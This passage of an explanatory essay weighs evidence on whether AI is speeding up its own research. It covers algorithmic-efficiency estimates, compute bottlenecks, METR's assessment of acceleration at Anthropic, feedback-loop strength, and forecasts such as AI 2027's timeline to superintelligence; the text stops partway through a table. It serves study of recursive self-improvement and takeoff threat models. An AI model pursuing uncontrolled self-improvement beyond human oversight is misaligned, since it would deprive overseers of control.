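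Josh You of Epoch AI thought that a hundredfold increase in computing power every three years might be feasible, but a company's capacity would have to grow almost fivefold a year. The total capacity of the world's chips grows 3.3-fold a year, and at that rate a hundredfold increase takes nearly four years.

### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

Researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency indirectly, by comparing models from different years and working out how much less computing power the newer ones needed to reach the same score. The estimates depend heavily on what the researchers count.

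| What the estimate covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|
| Core learning algorithms since 2018 | About 1.3 times |
| Algorithms alone, with data and model size fixed | About 1.6 times |
| Pretraining, 2012–2023 | About 3 times |
| All stages of training | 3.5 or 10 times |
| Matching an ability that a leading model already has | 16 to 60 times |

The lowest estimates of algorithmic progress, from *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* and *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, leave out gains from better training data, which may make up most of the total. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. An improvement of ten times a year would make the newer model a million times as efficient, but the two designs are too similar to plausibly account for a gain that large. Over the same period, developers moved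 from raw web pages to carefully filtered text and model-generated examples.

The highest figures, from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), measure how quickly the computing power needed to match an existing model falls. A commenter on the essay objects that the result depends on a few wasteful models, such as Grok 3, whose makers used huge amounts of computing power to compensate for poor algorithms, so later developers could match them with much less.

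Catching up is also easier because a small model can learn from a large one's answers. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the original model's abilities using 3 per cent of its training compute. This method requires a stronger model to already exist, so the catch-up rate is weak evidence of how fast the strongest model can improve.

The data are poor as well. Companies rarely publish how much computing power they use, and some trend lines are based on so few models that one implied a gain of 30,000 times a year. The usual statistical method assumes that every company's software is equally good at any given date. Dropping this assumption could cut the estimated growth rate to as little as a ninth of its original value. In the Epoch AI essay, Anson Ho's best guess is a gain of ten times a year across all stages of training, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between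 2 and 50.

This uncertainty makes λ/β, the returns to research, uncertain too. If research effort triples every year and algorithmic efficiency also triples, the ratio is 1, the threshold for acceleration. If efficiency instead grows by a factor of 10 a year, the ratio is 2.1, and if it grows by a factor of 1.6, the ratio is 0.43. The published estimates of algorithmic progress are therefore compatible with both a software explosion and a rapid slowdown.

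### Better models from smaller training runs

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in models' abilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That is less than a tenth of what GPT-5 would have needed a year earlier to continue the old GPT pattern. Outside estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high.

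Much of the improvement came after pretraining, from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's comparison of Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. The models predicted text almost equally well, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model but scored lower, at 137 to o3's 149.

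Progress has sped up since reinforcement learning became important. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Training compute doesn't seem to explain the more recent acceleration at Anthropic. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR "confidently" ruled out that explanation.

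Kaplan's figures seriously weaken the argument that better AI always needs a larger training run. They don't show that developing better AI needs fewer chips, because a company may run many experiments before it trains the model it releases. Epoch AI estimated that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

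### Steep curves and expensive inputs

Sceptics point to how much computing power each improvement takes. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, explains that a model's prediction error falls as a power law when developers increase computing power, data and model size. Each tenfold increase in computing power therefore removes about the same percentage of the error that training can still remove. If that percentage were 10, halving this error would take almost four million times as much computing power.

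Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a model's ECI score rises by about 15 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, effective compute (their product) grows 13.5-fold and the score rises by about 17 points a year. Exponential growth in the inputs therefore produces linear growth in the score. On this reading, AI progress resembles Thorstad's examples from chess and weather forecasting, and it will slow when growth in the inputs slows.

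Advocates reply that AI could multiply the number of researchers improving algorithms, while the staff of leading companies has only doubled or tripled each year. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, so that efficiency grew ninefold a year instead of threefold, the ECI score would rise by about 24 points a year even if training compute kept growing at the same rate.

The steady trends don't show whether algorithms improved because researchers had good ideas or because companies kept buying chips, since computing power and research effort rose together. If ideas drove the improvement, more researchers should speed it up. But if it depended on more chips, a surge of AI systems doing research on a fixed stock of chips could achieve much less.

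### Algorithms that pay off at large scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates which inventions made language models more efficient. An earlier study had estimated that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models, removed or replaced one improvement at a time, and measured how much more computing power the models then needed to reach the same loss.

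Most of the algorithmic improvements tested saved less than half of the computing power. Together, they made training about eight times as efficient, whereas multiplying their separate gains would have predicted a factor of nearly 22. Even combined with other inventions from the published literature, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale.

Comparing designs at different sizes narrowed the gap. The Transformer, the design behind modern language models, replaced an older one called the LSTM. An LSTM needed about eight times as much computing power as a Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. The Transformer's advantage therefore grew as developers trained larger models.

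Gundlach and colleagues then extended these curves along the average trend in notable models' training compute up to 2023, and could account for a 3,360-fold gain:

- The switch from the LSTM to the Transformer contributed a factor of 352.
- A better balance between model size and amount of training data, known as Chinchilla scaling, contributed a factor of 3.7.
- Everything else they included contributed a factor of about 2.6.

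Measured progress can continue for years after an invention of this kind. If a new design's advantage over the old one doubles with every tenfold increase in computing power, a company whose training compute grows 4.1 times a year will record an efficiency gain of about 53 per cent a year without inventing anything. The gain stops if the company stops buying chips. It also depends on the comparison, since a company that already uses the new design would see no progress relative to its own earlier models.

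Most forecasts of a software explosion treat efficiency gains as the product of research effort alone. This is a serious problem if a few old inventions and many new chips produced much of the gain, because forecasts based on past data would then overestimate what extra researchers could do with fixed hardware.

The evidence is still thin. The largest model in the scaling experiments had only 29 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and the results are extrapolated to about 100,000 times more computing power. The experiments also leave out reinforcement learning and better data. In his Epoch AI essay, Ho notes that models improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. Kaplan's figures for 2026 also fit that explanation.

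Past algorithms would favour scale even if other kinds were possible, because companies expected to have more chips every year and looked for methods that worked well on more chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI told to improve itself on fixed hardware might look for methods that get more from small training runs, as university laboratories already do. Rapid self-improvement could then continue, but it would depend on a kind of discovery that leading companies had little reason to make in the past decade.

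### Whether researchers can replace chips

Even if new algorithms work on existing chips, researchers need computing power to test them. They can make up for some missing experiments with more labour, for example by designing the others more carefully. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour can replace computing power. The two are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements, like the tasks in the weak-links argument, if it is below 1.

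Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, add σ to the equation for AI research. They assume that AI can do everything a human researcher does, and that the stock of chips is fixed. In terms of λ and β, their conditions for a software explosion are:

| Value of σ | What an explosion requires |
|---|---|
| Above 1 (substitutes) | λ larger than β |
| Exactly 1 | λ, multiplied by labour's weight in research effort, larger than β |
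| Below 1 (complements) | β below zero, so that ideas get easier to find |

The condition for complements, that discoveries make further discoveries easier, is very hard to meet. If they did, a fixed team of human researchers could have started an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. The case for a software explosion therefore depends on σ as much as on the returns to research.

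One study estimated σ, which measures how easily computing power and researchers can substitute for each other, from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. If the two are good substitutes, the companies should have used much more computing power per employee as a result. They did, and the estimate of σ was 2.58.

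The second version of Whitfill and Wu's model counts experiments instead of computing power. As models grow, a company needs larger experiments to test ideas for improving them, so an experiment near the size of the leading models can become more expensive even as each calculation gets cheaper. Whitfill and Wu found that the cost of such experiments had risen faster than wages. When they accounted for model size, their estimate of σ fell to −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value near zero would make researchers and large experiments almost perfect complements.

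The two versions give different results because they assume different reasons for the same purchases. One assumes that companies bought more computing power per employee because it was cheap, and the other that they bought it because larger models required it. Computing power was cheap at the same time as larger models required more of it, so 27 yearly observations from four companies can't separate the two effects.

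Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments, which is one of the things the model is supposed to explain. Epoch AI's estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 suggests a very different ratio, though the two figures may rest on different definitions of experiments. The error would do no harm if the true ratio were constant, but if it changed a lot over the years, both versions' estimates could be wrong, and the second version's badly wrong.

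If labour and computing power are complements, AI could not cause an explosion, but it could still cause a burst of progress. The burst would be much larger if σ were just below 1 than if it were near zero. Suppose labour and computing power each account for half of research spending, and AI makes labour unlimited. If σ is 0.5, research effort at most doubles. With λ at 0.6, progress would start about 50 per cent faster and then slow as ideas got harder to find. If σ is 0.8, effort could rise 16-fold, and progress could start about five times faster.

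AI might also loosen the limit by learning more from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the full-size result, a company can run a thousand tests with the chips that one full-size test would need. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI would be no better than people at such predictions. Gundlach and colleagues' results illustrate the difficulty of predicting from small tests, since the Transformer's advantage looked much smaller in small models than in large ones.

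Better evidence will probably have to come from inside AI companies. In an essay featured in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill call for experiments as the best way to make progress on the question. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, and suggest using AI workers instead of people to reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

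In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that no bottleneck has clearly stopped progress at Anthropic so far, although the company redacted METR's analysis of the subject. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that limiting research on new capabilities to 15 per cent of companies' computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. In their example of a company without the limit, such research takes 64 per cent. Their rough estimate implies that fewer experiments would slow the research without stopping it.

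### Data, money and electricity

Data could become scarce even if computing power does not. If better data produced most of the measured algorithmic progress, some of that progress will be hard to repeat, because a developer can remove the worst web pages from a training set only once. Material for reinforcement learning is easier to expand, because developers can create new tasks and AI can help design them. OpenAI and Anthropic already spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for their models.

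Cost limits how long training runs can keep growing. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a leading run has risen about 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a billion-dollar run would become a $100 billion run in less than four years, and after a little over eight years it would cost as much as the annual output of the United States. The trend would have to end well before then unless AI made the economy grow much faster.

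Companies have nevertheless committed to years of further growth. Fortune reported in November 2026 that a securities filing by Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter rate, so the company is relying on revenue continuing to rise steeply. Investors are paying for much of the industry's expansion in advance and could stop if the expected profits don't arrive.

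Data centres also need electricity and permission to build. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026. Projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion. These losses are small beside the industry's total plans, but they show that local politics can restrict growth even when companies have the money.

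### What would happen if chip growth slowed

A slowdown in chip production would affect training runs first. Companies could delay the effect by moving chips from experiments to final runs. If final runs use 10 per cent of research compute, this could make them at most ten times larger, which is about a year and a half of growth at the old rate. That would leave no chips for experiments, so in practice the delay would be shorter.

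The effect on algorithms is much less certain. The table shows how fast effective compute would grow under two assumptions. Both start with training compute growing 4.5 times a year and algorithmic efficiency growing 3 times a year. The table leaves out any extra help from AI researchers.

| Growth of training compute | If algorithms keep their pace | If algorithms slow in proportion |
|---|---|---|
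| 4.5 times a year | 13.5 times a year | 13.5 times a year |
| 2 times a year | 6 times a year | 3.3 times a year |
| None | 3 times a year | None |

In *Forecasting AI time horizon under compute slowdowns* (2025), Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker assume that algorithmic progress results from spending on computing power. In their model, when growth in computing power slows, so does growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. Because the assumption rules out a software explosion, the model can be used to estimate the effects of a computing bottleneck but not to test whether one exists.

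Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, supports the opposite view. He expects that progress could speed up as AI takes over more algorithmic research, even if training runs hardly grow, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. To replace growth in training compute completely, algorithmic progress would have to become about 2.4 times as fast. AI researchers could plausibly supply that increase if algorithmic progress kept its starting pace regardless of what happened to chips. If it depended on new chips, they would first have to find methods that improve models on the chips companies already have.

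Software progress could probably continue for some time without more chips. The small training runs of 2026 show that companies had not exhausted what they could do with a given amount of computing power, and existing chips could still run experiments. But those gains came while the world's stock of chips was more than tripling every year. No leading AI company has had to keep improving its models on a fixed stock, so past trends can't show how long such improvement could last.

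## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Most of the trends in computing power and algorithms date from years when AI gave researchers little help. Newer measurements, some from inside AI companies, show how much that has changed. The most detailed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because its researchers use AI. Even a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself could produce a speedup this large.

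### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to thezvi, the data they could see included benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of algorithmic efficiency, training compute, staff numbers, code output and spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

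The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After weighing the other evidence, METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed, but said that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. Most of the staff on the project held this view, though some disagreed, according to METR's text, which uncutnews.ch published in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

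METR's estimate depends partly on models the public has never used. Three of them, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in August that Model 2 was more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic put the acceleration at 1.7 times when it released Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

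METR ruled out a change in the growth rate of training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but computing power could still have contributed as much as it always had. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. If AI supplied 80 per cent of the extra speed, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

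Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant. Chan and Huamani quote METR's finding that AI can't yet make very significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", which suggested to METR that such contributions might come soon.

METR found no convincing evidence that a shortage of ideas, training compute, experimental compute or data would stop further progress in the next 12 months. This is its least secure conclusion, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more data arrived, and it warned that it might have missed some. METR had expected that diminishing returns and dependence on computing power would make a clear acceleration difficult without a notable increase in some other input.

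The estimate of a doubling could be too high. AECI covers tasks with checkable answers, on which AI tends to improve fastest. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look fast. If the normal rate was 20 per cent higher than the one METR measured, the acceleration falls from a factor of 1.9 to about 1.6. The estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates had risen again shortly before the assessment ended, and AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's effects in the real world.

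Outsiders can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk giving other developers a road map. thezvi takes the public version as a sign that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. That may be right, but METR also says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's are sure how to combine them.

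### Why researchers' own estimates mislead

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than METR found. In informal Slack polls, users of its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because one employee's gain differs from the company's, which also depends on slower steps such as experiments.

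People can even be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. In 2025 METR ran a trial that randomly allowed or forbade experienced open-source developers to use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 per cent, and outside experts predicted a cut of 38 to 39 per cent. According to 3Blue1Brown, a mathematics education site, the developers actually took 19 per cent longer with AI. Afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

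The trial tested tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence of how AI affects programmers now. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes newer data on how AI accelerates developers. The trial would also be hard to repeat, because developers have become too reluctant to work without AI. This leaves researchers without their most reliable method of measuring the effect, which is now large enough to matter.

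Surveys have partly filled the gap. Technical workers surveyed by METR in 2026 reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and Anthropic's staff reported a gain of about four times in March. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's survey provided little evidence about risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier research had shown that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get. The upward trend in all these surveys is probably real, since it appears in different groups, but the individual numbers are not very reliable.

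### What eight times as much code implies

Code output is easier to count. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors each merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In a July note, Thomas Kwa of METR estimated what this would mean for research, assuming that researchers had previously spent half their time coding and that AI helped with nothing else. In the simplest economic model, a researcher's total output then rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

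Kwa found that this answer barely depends on how well extra code can substitute for other work, such as thinking and planning. If it substitutes poorly, researchers would have little use for more code, so they would write eight times as much only if AI had made coding about 23 times as fast. That would free many hours for other work, and total output would rise by a factor of 2.75. If code substitutes very well, researchers would spend nearly the whole day coding, so they would write eight times as much if AI made coding only about four times as fast. Total output would then rise by a factor of about three.

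More lines of code may not mean proportionally more useful work. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is padded to the same degree, and AI speeds up routine code more than important code, the gain for researchers is only about 1.8 to 2.1 times. People also use AI to write code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, sometimes because they enjoy it. Kwa's central estimate was about 2.5 times, but others at METR disagreed with his assumptions.

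Research as a whole speeds up by less than the researchers do, because it also needs chips. Kwa used an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which labour has a weight of 0.55 and computing power a weight of 0.45:

overall speed-up = (gain in researchers' output)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

If computing power stays the same, making researchers 2.8 times as productive makes research go about 1.8 times as fast. To double the pace, they would need to be about 3.5 times as productive, which Kwa thought could happen within a year or so. His estimate of 1.8 is close to the 1.7 implied by METR's figures for Anthropic. Some of that agreement must be luck, since both estimates are rough and describe different months, but the two methods share almost no data.

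### Whether AI can choose the experiments

Faster coding helps less if people still have to decide what to test. Anthropic has compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude models from 2025 did better than the humans half the time, and that Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. In other tests, models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on optimization problems, but failed most of the complex debugging problems.

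Anthropic's comparison is evidence against the view that AI can carry out research but not direct it. Better research decisions would also ease any shortage of chips for experiments. But AI could do better than people on most of the decisions in a test and still be unable to make the biggest ones, such as which new training method to try in a months-long run. Kwa notes that, in the same month, Anthropic said the speed-up was concentrated in engineering rather than in research judgement.

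### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's descriptions of how much AI speeds up its research grew stronger during 2026. In April the company said it was "well short" of a sustained doubling caused by AI. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR reviewed both the public August report and a private version, and found that the public one understated the acceleration. In September, when it released Opus 5.5, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

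Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for how much AI speeds up research, which Kwa describes as a doubling of the pace. After METR published its findings, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Chan and Huamani report that McCandlish replied to METR that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against the policy.

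AI's part of the acceleration is about 1.7 times, based on METR's figures, and the same calculation applied to the confidence interval for AECI gives a range of 1.4 to 2.4. Cotra could be right that the company had already passed the threshold, but METR's public numbers aren't enough to establish it.

### How strong the feedback loop is

A speed-up shows that AI contributes to research. Whether the contribution can sustain itself depends on the loop strength, which Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September 2026 by combining three numbers:

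- **Returns to research.** Algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both roughly tripled every year, which puts λ/β at about 1.
- **Ability gained from efficiency.** Each 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises a model's ECI score by about 0.065 points.
- **Effort gained from ability.** This is how much more research a company gets done when its models improve by one ECI point. Nobody has measured it well.

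The first two numbers determine how large the third must be. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points, and the loop sustains itself only if those 0.065 points raise research effort by at least 1 per cent. Each full point must therefore raise it by about 15 per cent (1 divided by 0.065). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have been at the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

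Cunningham and colleagues then made a generous estimate of the real figure. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI helped programmers. If those 16 points produced the whole fourfold gain that staff later reported, each point added about 9 per cent, which gives a loop strength of 0.56. They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, so the true strength over this period was probably lower.

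The next table repeats the calculation for smaller gains. It also adds a case in which effort still tripled but efficiency grew tenfold a year, which is Ho's estimate for all stages of training.

| Gain in research effort over 16 ECI points | Gain per point | Loop strength if efficiency triples a year | Loop strength if it grows tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2 per cent | 0.14 | 0.29 |
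| 2 times | 4 per cent | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 9 per cent | 0.56 | 1.18 |

The loop rises above 1 only when the largest gain is combined with the fastest algorithmic progress. It therefore seems reasonable to conclude that AI research was not yet self-sustaining up to spring 2026, but this is not certain, because Ho's tenfold estimate deserves to be taken seriously.

The answer for today's models could also differ from the average, even if every number in the calculation is right. Cunningham and colleagues note that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so a point is probably worth more now than it used to be. If the fourfold gain was real but came entirely from the last eight of the 16 points, each of those points added about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold.

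Some of the recent rise in research effort can't be repeated indefinitely, however. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100 per cent, so it can't keep growing at that rate for long. If Anthropic made a similar shift, part of its acceleration came from moving chips to a new use. Once that shift reaches its limit, a feedback loop would have to produce any further acceleration of the same kind.

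### Why a doubling need not become a runaway

Like a nuclear reactor below its threshold, a loop that is too weak to sustain itself still amplifies what people put into it. Suppose growth in staff and chips produces one unit of progress a year, and the loop strength is 0.5. That unit makes AI better at research, which adds half a unit. The half adds a quarter, the quarter adds an eighth, and so on. The total approaches two units and stays there:

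eventual speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − loop strength)

| Loop strength | Eventual speed of progress |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.75 | 4 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
| 1 or more | Keeps rising |

With a loop strength of 0.5, the pace of progress doubles and then stops rising. If METR's figure of 1.9 were the final effect of a loop with constant strength, that strength would be about 0.47, with a confidence interval of 0.33 to 0.64. If AI caused only 80 per cent of the acceleration, the central estimate would fall to about 0.42.

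But progress may not have settled. With a loop strength of 1.1, the first round of feedback brings the total to 2.1 units, the second brings it to 3.3, and it keeps growing without limit. This runaway case passes through the same doubling at which the weaker loop stops, so a single measurement of a doubling isn't enough to distinguish the two.

A doubling in the pace of progress could even fade. If AI made researchers twice as productive once and then stopped improving, progress would speed up at first, then slow towards its old rate as the easier ideas ran out. One year of faster progress is too short to rule this out. The speed-up would be good evidence of a self-sustaining loop only if it lasted and then kept growing without faster growth in staff and chips.

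### Naam's case that the loop is far too weak

Naam published the most detailed sceptical reading on 27 September, about six weeks before METR's assessment. Using the model by Cunningham and colleagues, he concluded that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, so its current strength is 0.1 to 0.2 of what is needed. At that strength, AI eventually speeds up progress by 11 to 25 per cent. A 1.4-fold gain in research effort leads to a similar value in the earlier table.

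He argues that real AI research is much harder than the benchmarks suggest, and that impressive-looking numbers bring sharply diminishing returns. He thinks keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, so companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. He also found no sign of acceleration in measured progress. He still expects AI to advance very fast compared with other technologies, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

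Other people made similar estimates before the autumn. In spring 2026, Todd estimated about a fifth, and Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30 per cent during the year. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either.

The public scores are more mixed than Naam suggests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that on three of four measures of ability, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, jumped ahead of earlier models and then improved about two to three times as fast. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. Developers introduced reasoning models before October 2025, together with more reinforcement learning and longer computation for each answer. Those changes explain the faster trend without AI systems having contributed to the research, so the trend provides little support for a strong feedback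 loop.

Naam and METR differ partly because they had different data. thezvi accepts that the released models alone could be read as showing a single step up at Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. Such a step could be a lucky result or the effect of one unusually large model. That interpretation is much harder to defend once the unreleased models are included, because scores kept rising quickly after the step. Naam could not have included them, and anyone analyzing public scores will detect a change in pace months after the company developing the models does.

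METR also measured only one company, while public scores cover the whole industry. If Anthropic started from a low base and has been catching up with its rivals' methods, its rate of progress could double while the best model available improved at the usual rate. METR's warning about the slow years before October 2025 makes this plausible. Catching up can't be the whole explanation, since Anthropic's models were among the strongest available by late 2026, and a leader has fewer rivals to catch up with.

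Timing may explain the rest of the gap. If each new model helps researchers more than the last, a loop strength of 0.2 in the spring and about 0.45 in October would both fit the evidence. The two estimates could also be closer than they look, because the bottom of METR's range, where progress is 1.3 times as fast and AI causes 80 per cent of the gain, implies a strength of 0.19, which is within Naam's range.

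METR's central estimate is harder to reconcile with Naam's, but it also implies that the loop is about half as strong as it needs to be, if the loop's effects have settled. Growth rates were still rising in autumn 2026, which is a reason to doubt that they have, although heavier spending on AI agents could also have raised those rates.

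## Dated forecasts and how they have fared

Estimating when the feedback loop might sustain itself requires a forecast, because measurements only cover how strong the loop has been so far. People have been predicting dates for superhuman AI since the 1960s, and some of those dates have passed or are close.

### Forecasts based on hardware

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Kurzweil put the singularity in 2045, when he expected the machines built that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. Both reasoned mainly from the steady improvement of computers. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) lists other forecasts made in a similar way, by estimating how much computing the brain does and when machines will match it.

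| Forecaster | Forecast | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine more likely than not before 2000 | Wrong |
| Hans Moravec, 1988 | Human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010 | Wrong; he moved it to 2040 in 1999 |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 1999 and 2005 | Human-level AI by 2029, singularity in 2045 | Open |
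| Shane Legg, 2001 | Even chance of human-level AI by 2028 | Open |
| Ajeya Cotra, 2020 | Even chance by 2050 of AI that matters as much as the Industrial Revolution | Open |

Good's forecast, which did not use the brain method, failed. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, thinks the brain method has done surprisingly well, because Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg now look more accurate than most of their contemporaries.

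Even so, these forecasts give little support to the idea of a runaway increase in intelligence. Hardware trends can be used to estimate when human-level AI will become possible, but not what will happen afterwards. Vinge based his case for a runaway on an analogy with evolution. Kurzweil reached his 2045 date for the singularity by extending his computing curve 16 years past 2029, his date for human-level AI, and equating calculations per second with intelligence. If human-level AI does arrive in 2029, his forecast for 2045 will still be untested.

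### How AI 2027 dated the takeoff

The most detailed forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were somewhat later because they found a long delay more plausible than a very early arrival.

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated the speed of the takeoff. They assumed that AI would reach the level of a superhuman coder in March 2027 and that training compute would not grow after that. They listed a series of milestones and estimated how long human researchers would need to get from each one to the next without AI. They then shortened those times according to how much AI would speed up algorithmic progress. A speed-up of five means that one week with AI brings as much progress as five weeks without it.

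| Milestone | Median date | Research speed-up | Time humans alone would need to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: matches the best engineer at coding, but faster and cheaper | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 | 4 years, with a 15 per cent chance of none |
| Superhuman AI researcher: does the same for all AI research | July 2027 | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years |
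| Artificial superintelligence: vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task | April 2028 | 2,000 | – |

The 19 years of human work in the second row would take about nine months at a constant speed-up of 25. They take only four months because the speed-up rises towards 250 over that period.

The first speed-up is only fivefold because Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that a superhuman coder would make coding about a hundred times faster but hardly speed up the rest of research. They based the 25-fold speed-up mainly on surveys asking AI researchers about hypothetical situations.

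The later rows are little more than guesses. The 80 per cent range for the 19-year estimate is 2.3 to 380 years, and for the 95-year estimate it is 2.4 to a million years. If the 19 years of human work were instead 380, that step would take about six years rather than the median four months. Kokotajlo and Lifland's range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100, and they later added a warning that the forecast relies substantially on intuition.

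### How the dates moved

The group has revised its dates several times. In the table below, "automated coder" means AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
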